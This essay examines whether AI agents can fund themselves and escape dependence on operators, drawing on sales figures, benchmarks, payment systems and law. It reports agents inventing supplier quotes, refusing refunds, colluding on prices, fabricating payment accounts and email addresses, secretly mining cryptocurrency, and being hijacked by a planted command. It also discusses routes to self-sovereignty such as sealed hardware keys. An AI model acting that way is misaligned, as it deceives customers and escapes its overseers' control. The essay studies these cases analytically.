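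Even the $60,000 in first-month sales appears to far exceed what Felix cost to run. OpenClaw Report, an unsigned article, puts the running costs at about $1,500 a month, including two $200 subscriptions to Claude. If those figures are right, sales were about 40 times the costs. If each subscription replaced $21,000 of pay-per-use model calls, as one did for timetobuildbob, paying for those calls directly would raise the costs to about $43,000, which the first month's sales would still cover.

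TrustMRR's *Felix Craft* page gives some outside support for the sales, since it takes its revenue data directly from Stripe rather than from the agent. This is useful because Felix told the newsletter The Next New Thing that it had once reported its revenue wrong three nights in a row. In the same interview, Felix put its lifetime revenue at $177,417. TrustMRR listed only one active subscription in October 2026, which suggests that Felix has to keep finding new customers, though it uses three Stripe accounts and the others may hold more subscriptions. TrustMRR doesn't report costs.

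Eliason's contribution is harder to price. Felix said in the same interview that Eliason writes the plan, approves it each morning and makes the hard decisions. Eliason's posts about the agent had drawn hundreds of thousands of views, and he told Bankless that a podcast appearance had led to days of exceptional sales. The customers were largely people who had seen Felix and wanted an agent like it. The business could pay a manager a good salary to do Eliason's management work and still make a profit, but without his audience it might have had few customers.

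At least one agent, Felix, very probably brings in more than it costs, and it earns that money for an operator. Eliason said the money was all Felix's and not his, but a company holds it, and the people who control the company could spend it on something else.

There is much less evidence for agents that supposedly live on their own earnings. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports Wen's claim that thousands of his Conway agents were paying their own bills. It also says they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes, but that is evidence only of spending. The project's description says an agent that can't pay "stops existing", and its creator, Sigil, wrote in a note that he had bought more servers for it. Neither account includes a record of what any agent earned. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents with their own wallets rely on a single source of income, typically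 launching a cryptocurrency, so their income depends on speculators staying interested.

### Donations

An agent could also cover its costs with donations. The one that wrote to Toby Ord offered nothing in return, and the reported $50 for Pip's description of its existence was somewhere between a sale and a gift. A donor can give out of pity or curiosity without wanting a portrait or a research brief, so donations could support an agent that isn't good at any paid work.

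At least one agent has received more from gifts than from sales. In *Agent Economics*, the agent kai-familiar listed about 19,950 sats in gifts and 9 from automated paid services. At $100,000 per bitcoin, that would be about $20 and one cent. The agent's operator still paid for the model.

Income from donations is fragile. Suppose an agent costs $300 a month to run and sends 1,000 emails a month at two cents each, asking every recipient for $20. It needs $320 to break even, so 16 people, or 1.6 percent of recipients, have to give.

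Suppose that 20 of those 1,000 people would each give $20 a month to some agent, but only to one. A single agent that wrote to them would collect $400 and finish the month $80 ahead. If two agents wrote to the same people and split the gifts, each would collect $200 and lose $120. With fifty agents, each would collect $8, which is less than its emails cost.

The example is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that people stay equally willing to give no matter how much mail they receive. Sebo received dozens of messages and answered none. If one irritating agent leads a recipient to unsubscribe from all iLands mail, every other agent on the platform also loses a possible donor.

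A single rich donor could make up for thousands of refusals. The $50,000 that Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would pay a $300 monthly bill for almost 14 years. But Truth Terminal was an unusual bot that was already attracting attention, and later agents that ask for money are less novel.

### What a tenfold change would do

Models may become much cheaper, and agents may find more customers. The table shows the share of its costs that each of three agents covered, and the share it would cover if its costs fell to a tenth or its income grew tenfold. Either change would have the same effect on the share.

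| Agent | Monthly cost | Monthly income | Share covered now | After one tenfold change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish developer's agent, server only | $300 | $1.11 | 0.4% | 4% | 37% |
| samiopenlife | $900 | $19 | 2% | 21% | 211% |
| *The Real Cost*, without the cryptocurrency | $303 | $5 | 2% | 17% | 165% |
| *The Real Cost*, with the cryptocurrency | $303 | $205 | 68% | 677% | 6,767% |

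The Polish developer's agent would still lose money after both changes, and samiopenlife would need both to break even. The agent in *The Real Cost* would need only one if its cryptocurrency was worth what the author thought. Felix could still cover its costs with a tenth of its first month's Stripe sales.

Lower costs might help the agents less than the table suggests, because their competitors and customers would benefit too. Tangermann pointed out that if Futurism wanted AI-written articles, it could generate them for free with ChatGPT. If an agent's research brief costs a tenth as much to produce, other agents can undercut its $20 price, and more clients can make their own.

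More capable models might raise agents' income. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* predicts that some self-sustaining agents could get started from late 2027, though many would fail. Its forecast extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On that forecast, agents would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long plan only from January 2029. But reliability wouldn't solve the main problem of the Polish agent, which couldn't find a customer even though nobody had rejected its work.

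An agent can also lower its costs by shutting down between jobs. Qu and colleagues note that making a profit some of the time could be enough. If running costs $10 a day, an agent that sells one $20 job a month can break even by running for two days and then staying dormant until the next order, provided that somebody stores its files for free and wakes it when a customer writes.

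## How well agents earn when tested

Tests give a fairer picture of agents' earnings than the accounts that agents and operators choose to publish, because testers pick the jobs in advance and count every failure.

To fund itself, an agent has to find someone willing to pay, deliver work they accept, collect the money, and spend less than it takes in. Four tests each cover part of this. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that people have already completed for pay. Vending-Bench has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a real shop in an office. AI Village asked agents to raise money for charity.

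| Test | Finding a buyer | Delivering acceptable work | Getting paid | Covering its own costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Not tested | Human judges decide | Not tested | Testers pay |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated customers | Simulated customers, some wanting refunds | Play money | Possibly, in play money |
| Project Vend | Mostly the company's own staff | The same staff | Real money | Shop pays for stock, Anthropic supplies the model |
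| AI Village fundraising | Real strangers | Nothing to deliver | Real donations to charity | Project pays |

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers on the job site Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000. All 240 projects together were worth $143,991.

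An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work. Three people independently compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, compared with an average of roughly $600 across all the projects, so Manus had succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs. Many of the agents' submissions were poor or incomplete, and nearly 18 percent had corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

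Newer models have since scored higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best score rose sixfold in under eight months. Fable 5 ranks first in the public table of results, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which does not yet include scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

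Some of the gain came from better working conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The testers also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use.

A freelancer who is paid only for accepted work has to recover the cost of every failure from the successes. Dividing the spending limit by the success rate gives the most that each accepted project could have cost:

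| Agent | Spending limit per project | Projects accepted, of 240 | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | $30 | 6 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 15 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 20 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 38 | $947 |

Actual costs were lower because the testers set the limits high enough that most runs would finish below them. But the table shows that the success rate can improve much more than the cost does. If accepted projects still paid $287 on average, Fable 5 would have to spend less than about $45 per attempt to break even.

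The index's own measure of savings compares the professional's price with that of the cheapest agent whose work passed. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts. That is reasonable for tracking how cheaply someone could get a job done, but it would overstate how well an agent could support itself on its fees.

An agent working as a freelancer could beat these averages by taking only suitable jobs. If it stuck to sound effects and logos, clients might accept most of its work. But it would have to identify the jobs it can do well, and the index offers some evidence that agents do this poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier model and tuned it on older agents. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. If an agent used such a judge to decide what to send, clients would accept at most about a third of its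 submissions.

The judge can miss faults that a client would find later. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture made by an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A client who saw only the picture might have paid, then asked for a refund when the builder opened the model.

Qu and colleagues write that the index demonstrates agents completing projects on Upwork, but no agent in it dealt with an Upwork client, so none had to win the job, ask what the client meant or agree on a price. The index also excludes work, such as tutoring, that depends on contact with the customer. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole profession.

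### A simulated vending machine

Running a business requires an agent to keep making sensible decisions for a long time. Vending-Bench 2, the current version of Andon Labs' test, gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

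*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary, lists average final balances of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $6,144 for GPT-5.4 and $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. All three multiplied their starting money more than tenfold. But Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make a little over $60,000 in the year, so these agents missed most of the available profit.

In another version of the test, several agents run competing machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents shared customers, so that figure isn't comparable with the others.

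Some agents also cheated. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.7 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, refunded everyone and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the competitive version of the test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved, and Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. The instructions encourage some of this by telling the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. A real customer who never got a refund could go to the card company or court, so conduct that makes money in the simulation might ruin a real business.

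Vending-Bench 2 may be the only one of the four tests that charges agents for the text their models write. According to the unsigned summary, the instructions include a price of $100 per million output tokens. A run produces 60 to 100 million of them, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000. If the simulation deducts that amount, the published balances are what the agents had left after paying for their own model calls, which would be impressive. Even then, the agents don't have to find customers, because simulated customers come to the machine on their own.

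### A shop with real customers

Project Vend tested a similar business with human customers, who could argue with the agent. In 2025 a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15. It let staff talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

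A second phase used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and another agent acting as manager. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the project had expanded to New York and London. It gave much of the credit to a procedure that made the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Staff could still talk the agents into bad deals.

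The improvement from one phase to the next suggests that some of the early losses came from a poor set-up rather than a fixed limit of the models. But most of the customers worked for the company that had built the agent, and many were curious about the experiment. This captive market made the shop a much easier business than selling research briefs to strangers.

Andon Labs' agents have since worked outside the office. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a news page about the company, mentions two agents, Luna and Mona, that have managed physical shops. It reports that Mona made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, very roughly $4,600, and lost money on one event in return for exposure. The page doesn't include Mona's costs, so it's unclear whether the agent made a profit.

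### Raising money from strangers

The agents in AI Village were in a situation closer to that of an agent like Pip, because they had to approach strangers. Sage, the non-profit that runs AI Village, began in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. They raised about $2,000, while more capable models raised $510 the next year.

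Two campaigns are too few to show that better models raise less, and the first may have benefited from being new. People also helped the agents. Sage chose the goal and supplied the accounts, and viewers could chat with the agents during the first campaign. Donors were giving to a charity, so their donations don't show that they would have paid an agent's server bill.

Later goals produced better evidence of how the agents approach strangers. Willison (2025) reports in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or invented claims. Many can't have reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

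By Christmas 2025 the agents had a new goal of performing random acts of kindness, and at least one had become better at finding people. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, in the record of a change he had made to public code, and wrote to thank him for his life's work. Sending the email took about six minutes and several sessions, because the agent had to click through Gmail and kept stopping before it had finished.

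Pike was furious, though the message asked him for nothing. AI Village responded by telling its agents not to send unsolicited emails. The agent could by then easily find real addresses, but it was still hard for it to find people who wanted to hear from it. Better models may choose recipients more carefully. But they could also increase the unwanted email that people like Pike receive, because more agents would be able to find real addresses.

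### How much the early scores still count for

A low score from 2025 is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Agents surpassed the 2.5 percent score on the Remote Labor Index within eight months. Other tests show rapid change too. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* table, which covers professional tasks in 13 groups of industries, GPT-5.6 Sol passes 30.3 percent and the newer Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 percent.

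Predicting which jobs agents will be able to do next is harder. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, so the growing length of the tasks agents can finish is a useful measure of progress. But in freelance work, the Center for AI Safety found that the agents it tested succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. An agent that can now program for a whole day might therefore be no better at the $20 jobs it offers to do.

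*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A client paying $20 would probably demand less than an employer, but might also have less patience for correcting mistakes.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of difficult work in eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design, on which the best model scored 12 percent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives the average cost of an attempt as $51.41 for that model, Claude Opus 5.5, and $16.29 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which came second with 10.9 percent. Each success therefore cost about $428 with Opus 5.5 and $149 with Carbon, so an agent that had to pay its own bills would choose Carbon.

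Even these figures can't show whether either agent would make a profit, because the tasks have no market price. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that the field lacked comprehensive tests measuring an agent's revenue and running costs together. They noted that some models already cost only about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, an agent could work nonstop for a week on a $200 project and have $32 left, if the client accepted the result.

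A test without this gap would be fairly simple to design. The testers would give each agent a fixed sum and charge it the full price of its model, server and tools. Nobody would publicise the experiment, and only payments from strangers would count as income. After six months, the testers would publish the balance of every agent, including any that had run out of money. Fifty agents with $500 each would cost at most $25,000 in starting capital, less than one researcher's yearly salary.

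### Competing with the customer's own model

A more capable model doesn't necessarily help an agent earn more, because the agent's customers can use the same model. If Fable 5 doubles the share of logos that an agent gets right, a café owner who asks Fable 5 for a logo herself gets the same improvement.

Suppose a research brief costs $2 in model calls, whether a client or an agent makes them. A client who produces the brief herself also spends ten minutes writing the request and checking the result, and she values that time at $8. She would pay an agent at most $10, and less if she still has to check its work. If the agent spends $5 finding each client, plus the $2 on model calls, its profit is at most $3.

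In general, if the agent and the client use equally good models at the same price, the agent can make a profit only when

cost of finding and serving a client < value of the client's time and trouble saved

A cheaper model doesn't make this condition easier to meet, because the model's price appears on both sides and cancels out. Many iLands agents would struggle to meet it. If one sale takes a thousand emails at two cents each, the brief would have to save the client more than $20 worth of effort.

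Competition from other agents reduces the profit further. A second agent with the same model can offer the $10 brief for $9, and a third for $8. The price keeps falling until it barely covers the $7 each agent spends, which leaves nothing to save for a month without work. Agents built on the same model are also likely to have similar ideas. If one notices that dentists need help with their websites, a thousand others may notice it the same week and write to the same dentists.

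Price-fixing is one way to avoid price competition, and agents have tried it. In the competitive vending test, the models began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would stand on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. An agreement among thousands of anonymous agents would be even harder to keep, and clients could still use a chatbot themselves.

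There are signs that clients are already doing so. According to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), Upwork's managers acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The median Remote Labor Index project and nearly every offer from an iLands agent would fall into that range. Huxiu also cites the data company Vollna, which found that Upwork clients posted fewer projects in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32 percent and translation down 20 percent. Clients might have cut back for other reasons too, but one would expect AI to replace freelancers first on small, simple jobs.

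SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. The study found a smaller effect, with demand in the kinds of work most exposed to AI falling by about 7 percent after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, ratings and job history also became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. This might help a new agent that has no reputation and can charge very little, but the next agent can take its clients by charging less.

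An agent can still make a profit when it has competition. People often pay for things they could do themselves, and an agent that already has the details of a client's business may save the client more than ten minutes. The software around a model also affects how much work it can complete. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of projects with one set of tools and 0.8 percent with another. An agent with an unusually good set-up could do work that its clients couldn't easily reproduce, at least until somebody copied it.

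Demand for some larger jobs is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but Huxiu describes a similar split. The freelancers who do well are experienced, use AI, and take responsibility for a complicated result. Their clients could buy the same model for a few dollars, but they pay extra for someone who will deal with any problems in the result.

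## What still ties an agent to people

Some clients pay extra for someone to take responsibility, which no agent can do in its own name. An agent also runs on a model and a server that usually belong to other people, and it looks for work on websites that can refuse it. It would be free of a sponsor only if it held everything it needs and no single person or company could take any of it back.

| What the agent needs | Who can take it away today |
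|---|---|
| A way to be paid | A bank, payment company or cryptocurrency exchange, the issuer of some digital currencies, or anyone with a copy of the wallet's key |
| Accounts and identity | The website or email provider, or the person in whose name the account stands |
| A model | The model provider or, if the weights are public, whoever runs the computer |
| A computer | The hosting company, or whoever pays the bill or has the login |
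| Legal standing | Nobody, because no agent has it and a person or company has to act in its place |

### Tenner's twenty hours

On 2 September 2026, Schneier published an email from an agent that had $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to reach $10. The agent signed itself Tenner and said it ran on Anthropic's Claude. It had three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

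After twenty hours, Tenner listed what had stopped it. Many sites ran automated checks for bots, and some refused traffic from data centres like the one that housed its server. One forum deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old. Payment companies and freelance marketplaces would have taken about two days to pay out, longer than the experiment lasted.

Tenner also had too little money to compete for some of the work. On a marketplace built for agents, the only task that would have paid out in time required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50, and Tenner had a little over a third of the stake. It calculated that the rewards advertised there were about twice the money set aside to pay them.

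According to the email, identity checks blocked Tenner "zero times", because something else always stopped it first. That result probably depends on the one-day deadline. Over a month, slow payments and new accounts would have mattered much less, and the payment companies would have had time to ask whom they were paying, a question Tenner's rules would have left it no acceptable way to answer.

Other evidence suggests that identity does matter. In August 2026 Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the payments industry, relayed an email whose sender said it was hard to be paid without a human existence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins the two fields, cites tests of whether models could copy themselves to outside servers. The models managed many of the steps but struggled particularly with identity verification.

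Nobody has verified Tenner's account. When a blog reader suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, Schneier answered "Possibly", and added that both emails he had published read like AI writing, but a person could have asked an AI to write them. Even if the account is accurate, Tenner's operator chose its goal and supplied the server.

Tenner complained that websites refused it just as they would a bot that didn't admit to being an AI. Some of Schneier's readers worried that this would teach agents to hide what they are. The second email, whose sender also called itself an autonomous agent, described a defence aimed at language models. The sender said it had read the application forms of 257 communities on Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Eight of the forms contained an instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow, revealing itself.

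Eight forms out of 257 is only 3 percent, but the two emails give little reason to think agents are finding it easier to open accounts. Qu and colleagues recommend this kind of friction to limit agents that have no owner. Tenner's experience suggests that it works, at least against an agent that follows its rules and has only a day.

### What a wallet changes

Anyone can create a cryptographic wallet without showing identification, so some developers claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that an agent remains a tool as long as a person has to open its bank account, sign its contracts and process its payments. An agent with a wallet no longer needs the bank account.

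Xu proposes replacing ordinary contracts with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it when someone meets the agreed condition. For example, one agent could hire another to run a calculation by putting the fee into a smart contract. The contract would pay the second agent once it supplied proof that it had done the work, so it wouldn't matter that neither agent could sue the other.

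Xu also points out that agents may make payments too small for the card networks. If a card processor charges at least $0.30 per payment, sending $0.001 for one call to a model would cost at least 300 times the amount sent. Some blockchain networks can process a payment for a fraction of a cent.

A smart contract suits a calculation because software can check the proof. It is less suited to the jobs iLands agents advertise, since no program can reliably decide whether a client should be satisfied with a portrait. Virtuals, a platform where agents trade with one another, leaves such decisions to a separate evaluator agent. Mao and colleagues warn that this gives attackers a new target, because anyone who compromises the evaluator can affect who gets paid.

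Allen and colleagues reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because they think it confuses two meanings of the word. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. Blockchain developers call a program autonomous if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet automates payments, so the agent can make them without a person approving each one, but software connected to an ordinary bank account can do that too. The wallet doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and whoever runs the server can still switch it off.

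This reply is convincing about the agent, but a wallet does make a difference to the money. Shutting down an agent's server doesn't give the hosting company the right or the ability to spend the agent's coins. If the only copy of the wallet's key was on that server, perhaps nobody will ever spend them.

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) regard this lack of outside control as a danger. A bank can often freeze an account or reverse a mistaken transfer, but generally nobody can do either on a blockchain. That can hurt the agent's owner as well as the public. They describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 after someone secretly gave it a false command.

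Companies still control some of the places an agent's money passes through. An exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money can refuse a customer. The issuer of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to match the value of a currency such as the dollar, may be able to freeze individual holdings. Allen and colleagues report that the issuers Circle and Tether do this in response to sanctions requests. Circle issues USDC, so it could have frozen the 22.61 USDC held by the Polish developer's agent without having the key to the agent's wallet.

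Bitcoin has no issuer that could do the same, but its price changes a lot. If an agent owes $10 a day for a server, its savings in bitcoin might cover 30 days one week and 20 the next. Most agents that use x402 therefore pay in stablecoins, which have a steady price, even though an issuer controls them.

Some wallets for agents are designed to keep a person in charge. In one described in the documentation for TON, a blockchain network, the user creates the wallet and registers a key that the agent can use to sign payments. The user can withdraw the money or replace or cancel the agent's key at any time. In the terms used earlier, such an agent earns for an operator, even if it makes many payments by itself.

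### Payment systems built for agents

Payment companies have begun to build systems for agents, and these differ in how much they require of the person behind the agent. x402 requires very little, since the buyer and seller need no existing billing relationship and no person has to authorise the payment. Sales through x402 are still tiny, but an agent with a funded wallet can use it to buy some services without a human customer's name.

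AP2, which Google announced in 2025, has the user sign a digital mandate that records what the agent may buy, so that a shop or bank can later check whether the agent had permission. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026. They judged the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, to be the most mature system they reviewed. It was already operating and let an agent pay once for a service or draw on money set aside for a longer session.

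Catena sells a service to businesses whose agents spend money. By its own description, the agent proposes a payment, and the customer's policy approves it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The service records every payment, even one of $0.001, along with the agent that started it and what the customer had authorised. This is attractive to a business because its agent can buy things quickly, and the record shows who was responsible if the agent buys the wrong thing.

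Another group of proposals would give the agent a reputation of its own. Allen and colleagues describe a draft standard, ERC-8004, as a set of public registries where agents can post their identities and evidence of their past work. Mao and colleagues instead describe it as a way to limit how agents spend tokens and to revoke their permission. A registry can show that an entry hasn't changed, but somebody still has to vouch that it is true. A bad reputation also doesn't protect an agent's first victims, so Allen and colleagues suggest automatic spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its payments look abnormal.

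There is good evidence that people are becoming less involved in individual payments, because some of these systems are in use. There is less evidence that people are becoming less involved in the arrangement as a whole. A business that lets an agent spend its money usually wants more records and more ways to stop the agent.

### Hosted models and open weights

Every step an agent takes requires a model. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers.

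The model provider can close the account, raise the price, refuse certain requests or retire the model. It also receives everything the agent sends to the model, so it might notice misuse. MJ Rathbun's operator limited what each provider could see by switching between several, but any of them could still have refused to serve the agent.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on a suitable computer. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or see what they are doing. People can also retrain the model, so the safeguards it shipped with may not last.

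Running a capable model takes a powerful machine. Truth Terminal's model has 70 billion weights, which fill about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 35 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Tenner's email implies that its server had 2 gigabytes. That is enough to run the software that sends requests to Claude, but not a large model, so Tenner depended on Anthropic no matter how freely it could use its own server.

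The cost of running its own model may be a bigger obstacle for an agent than the technical difficulty. An agent that uses a hosted model pays only for the text it processes, whereas one that rents a machine to run its own model pays by the hour, whether or not it has clients. If a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, 30 days would cost $1,440, about five times the $287 that the agent in *The Real Cost of Running AI Agents 24/7* spent on model calls. Most agents that struggle to pay for a hosted model would run out of money faster if they ran their own.

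A cheaper compromise is to buy access to an open model by the token from a hosting company that serves many customers. That company can still cut off an agent, but several others may offer the same model, and the agent's behaviour would change little if it switched. The agent would still need at least one company willing to sell to it. With a closed model such as Claude, the developer decides who may sell access.

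Agents' reliance on AI companies for a model is loosening more clearly than their other ties to people. Developers have already released the weights of many capable models, and nobody can undo that. Qu and colleagues report that the cost of running models is falling quickly and that some services sell access to them for cryptocurrency. Buterin objected to Sigil Wen's project because an agent can't be sovereign while it relies on OpenAI and Anthropic. That objection wouldn't apply to an agent that ran an open model, though the agent would still need somewhere to run it.

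### The computer underneath

Qu and colleagues divide the path to a self-sovereign agent into four levels. At the first, a sponsor supplies everything. At the second, the agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on one host or on an account that requires identification. Anyone who can shut down that host can disable the agent, however much money it has.

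The hosting company can shut down an agent's server, and so can anyone with the login. If a person's card pays for the server, cancelling the card will eventually shut it down too. iLands agents are even more dependent, because PawLogic controls both their platform and their tokens.

Agents have occasionally used computers in ways their developers didn't intend. Marino and Juels cite a case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where researchers found that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain). This is better evidence of an agent seeking resources without instructions than any of the emails asking for $20. But it is weak evidence of independence, since the agent was running in a system its developers controlled.

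Renting a computer without a bank account is becoming easier. Qu and colleagues mention cloud services that accept cryptocurrency, and Allen and colleagues describe networks through which people rent out their own machines. These networks can be much cheaper than a large cloud company. Allen and colleagues think small jobs, such as running a trained model, are likely to be cheaper there, but they say nobody has made systematic comparisons.

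A more important change may come from trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a computer chip that hide a program's data from the machine's owner. If an agent created its wallet key inside one, and the program never revealed it, no person would have a copy. The agent would then control its money in a way that Truth Terminal never has, since Ayrey could always move the bot's coins. Marino and Juels report that developers can already run agents on a network of machines with this hardware.

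The machine's owner can still turn it off. The arrangement relies on the chip's manufacturer, and Allen and colleagues warn that the hardware may be vulnerable to attack. A developer would also have to be willing to give up the key.

### Who owns the money and who answers for the harm

An agent can control money without owning it. Owning property requires legal personality, which both people and companies have. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations (quoted in Artificial Lawyer, *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*, 2025). The bundle includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued. Different kinds of legal person can have different bundles, so a legislature could in principle give software only some of these rights.

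In the United States, software has none of them, but people can make contracts through it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in an unexpected way.

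Suppose an agent orders $500 of server time and can't pay. The hosting company would normally have a claim against the operator who started the agent, much as if the operator had placed the order by hand. If the operator has died, the company could seek payment from the estate. If it can't identify any operator, it will probably close the account and lose the $500, so hosts have a good reason to ask for payment in advance.

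Financial regulation also depends on identifying a responsible person. Allen and colleagues explain that guidance from FinCEN, the US anti-money-laundering agency, treats businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency as money transmitters, with the duties that follow, but not people who only use it. In the prosecution over Tornado Cash, a service that made cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, the central question was whether someone was running a business, not merely who had written the code. If an agent sets up and runs a financial service without instructions, it is unclear who the operator is.

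In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the proposal never became law. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the people and organisations that provide or deploy AI systems. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy data.

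The directive leaves some gaps that matter for agents. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client who lost money by relying on a bad research brief would have to claim under contract law or other national rules. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that built a volunteer's free agent code into a product could therefore owe compensation under the directive, even though the volunteer might not.

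The UK is at an earlier stage of this debate. AI can't currently be held legally liable there, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), so claims have to be brought against people or companies. The Law Commission's discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* aims to identify areas in need of reform. It proposes no changes, but it raises legal personality for AI as a possibility. New Law Journal reports that the commissioners think AI isn't yet advanced enough to warrant it but may be "in the near future".

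One argument for granting AI systems legal personality is that it could fill gaps in liability when nobody else is clearly responsible. But Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* notes that the law would need some way to punish an AI system that committed a crime. A fine would have little effect on an agent with no money.

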